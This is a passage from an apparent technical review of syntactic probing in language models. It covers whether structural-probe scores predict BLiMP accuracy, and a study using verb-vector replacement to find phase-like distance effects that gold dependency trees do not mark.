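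They trained three syntax probes for each model on the Penn Treebank, with trees from an automatic parser. Two of them were the structural probe and the version of Limisiewicz and Mareček that separates rotation from scaling. The third predicts each word's head. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they subtracted each word's input embedding from its later vectors. They then applied the probes to the correct BLiMP sentences and used regression to see whether the attachment scores predicted the models' accuracy:

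| Probe | Change in BLiMP accuracy per 10 points of probe score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Structural probe (UUAS) | +1.3 points | 0.12 |
| Rotation and scaling (UUAS) | +1.3 points | 0.16 |
| Head prediction (UAS) | 0.0 points | 1.00 |

None of the relationships is statistically significant. On individual phenomena, the two distance probes predicted accuracy only for anaphor agreement, such as the choice between *himself* and *herself*. Agarwal and colleagues don't trust this result much, because a control probe also had a significant correlation with accuracy on one phenomenon, irregular word forms, even though it learns distances between the meanings of words with the same part of speech.

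They conclude that probing does "not at all" predict performance on these tests, which is more than the comparison between models can show. The structural probe's figures imply a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The models also have similar scores, roughly 65 to 80 UUAS and 78 to 86 percent on BLiMP, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

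Two comparisons within models better support the conclusion of Agarwal and colleagues. In the first, they checked whether the probe recovered the edge that seemed to matter most, such as the one between subject and verb, in four difficult sets of pairs. In three of the sets, for most models, either the probe or the model was right and the other wrong in 40 to 60 percent of cases. If each were right 60 percent of the time, independently of the other, this would happen in 48 percent of cases. In the second comparison, they tested whether UUAS was higher on sentences where the model made the right choice. It was significantly higher for at least five of the 32 models in only 8 of the 67 sets. This test is weaker, because sentences from one template have nearly the same tree, and most of their edges are irrelevant to the choice.

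Comparing subject-verb edges also has a limitation, at least for models that read from left to right. Such a model assigns a probability to *are* using the vectors of the preceding words, and computes the vector for *are* only after reading it. A probe that links *keys* to *are* therefore uses information that was not available when the model predicted the verb. The model could have identified the right subject without leaving it in a form the probe recovers afterwards, or the probe could recover the link even though the model had not identified the right subject.

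Hewitt and Manning can answer that their claim was about the geometry of the representation, not how the model uses it, so a negative result about behaviour doesn't refute it. But they also suggest that tree distances could explain how models handle subject-verb agreement. The results of Agarwal and colleagues, including Manning, count against that suggestion, or at least show that high probe scores are no evidence for it.

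Changing a model's vectors tests whether the model uses the information in them more directly than comparing scores does. Hernandez and Andreas found linear transformations of BERT's last layer that selectively removed its ability to handle agreement in nouns and verbs. This shows that BERT uses some grammatical information in a linear form, but not that it uses tree distances. Tucker, Qian and Levy, also cited by Agarwal and colleagues, altered the information that a probe had identified. This changed the models' output in predictable ways in some cases, but not consistently across models or probes.

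### Distinctions that the gold trees don't mark

A high UUAS shows that a probe reproduces the annotators' trees, but the vectors may also contain structure that those trees leave out. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* looked for such structure in questions like these:

| Question | Words compared | Tree distance | Linear distance | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
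| What did she see him eat? | him–eat | 1 | 1 | baseline |
| What did she expect him to eat? | him–eat | 1 | 2 | longer |
| What did she think he ate? | he–ate | 1 | 1 | shorter |

The study trained ordinary structural probes on the English Web Treebank and applied them to 1,000 sets of three questions. Instead of UUAS, it measured how much the predicted distance between two chosen words changed from the first type of question to the other two. The tree distance between the words is the same in all three questions, so a probe that reproduced its training target perfectly would show no change.

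In all 13 models, the distance was longer in the infinitive (*him to eat*) and shorter in the finite clause (*he ate*), each in most layers. Linear distance could account for the first difference but not the second. The differences were small, typically 0.1 to 0.3 compared with a baseline of about 2 to 3, so they would seldom change a spanning tree and would usually leave UUAS unchanged.

The paper's explanation comes from Minimalist syntax, a theory in Chomsky's tradition in which the grammar completes a sentence in units called phases. The paper proposes that models represent words in the same phase as closer together. A finite clause such as *he ate* is a phase containing both the subject and the verb. The infinitive has a phase boundary between the subject and the verb but lacks the larger phase that would contain them both.

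A simpler possibility is that the main verb makes the difference, since *think* and *expect* differ in meaning. To test this, the study compared "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?" The distance was again longer in the infinitive in all 13 models.

The longer distance in the infinitive may instead come from the gold trees used to train the probes. The paper acknowledges that, on some analyses, *him* depends on *expect* instead of *eat*, which would put *him* two edges from *eat*. It checked the distances with an automatic parser, not with the probes' training annotations, which may follow that other analysis. But that analysis would also put *what* three edges from *him* in the infinitive and only two from *he* in the finite clause. In all 13 models, the probes put *what* further from *he* than from *him*.

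Even when the tree distance stays the same, the probe's training could still affect the measured distance. Structural probes fit their targets only loosely, and a probe might place *he* close to an adjacent past-tense verb just because *he* is an unusually clear case of a subject there. The paper therefore also changed the models' internal vectors without changing the words. It replaced the main verb's vector, for instance that of *expect*, with the vector of a verb from the other type of question, such as *think*, and measured the distances in later layers.

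If the explanation is right, replacing *expect* with *think* should bring *him* and *eat* closer together and move *what* away from *him*. The opposite replacement should reverse both changes. All four predicted changes occurred in 8 of the 13 models, and in 11 models at least one replacement produced both of its predicted changes. Because the words stay the same, neither the intervening *to* nor the form of the pronoun can have caused the shifts. In five models, at least one change did not occur or went the wrong way, and the paper has no general explanation for these exceptions.

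The experiment shows that the main verb's vector influences how the model represents the words after it. A probe can detect this influence, although the probe's gold trees do not mark it. Phases are one possible explanation for the pattern. The paper leaves open whether the models use these differences to predict words.
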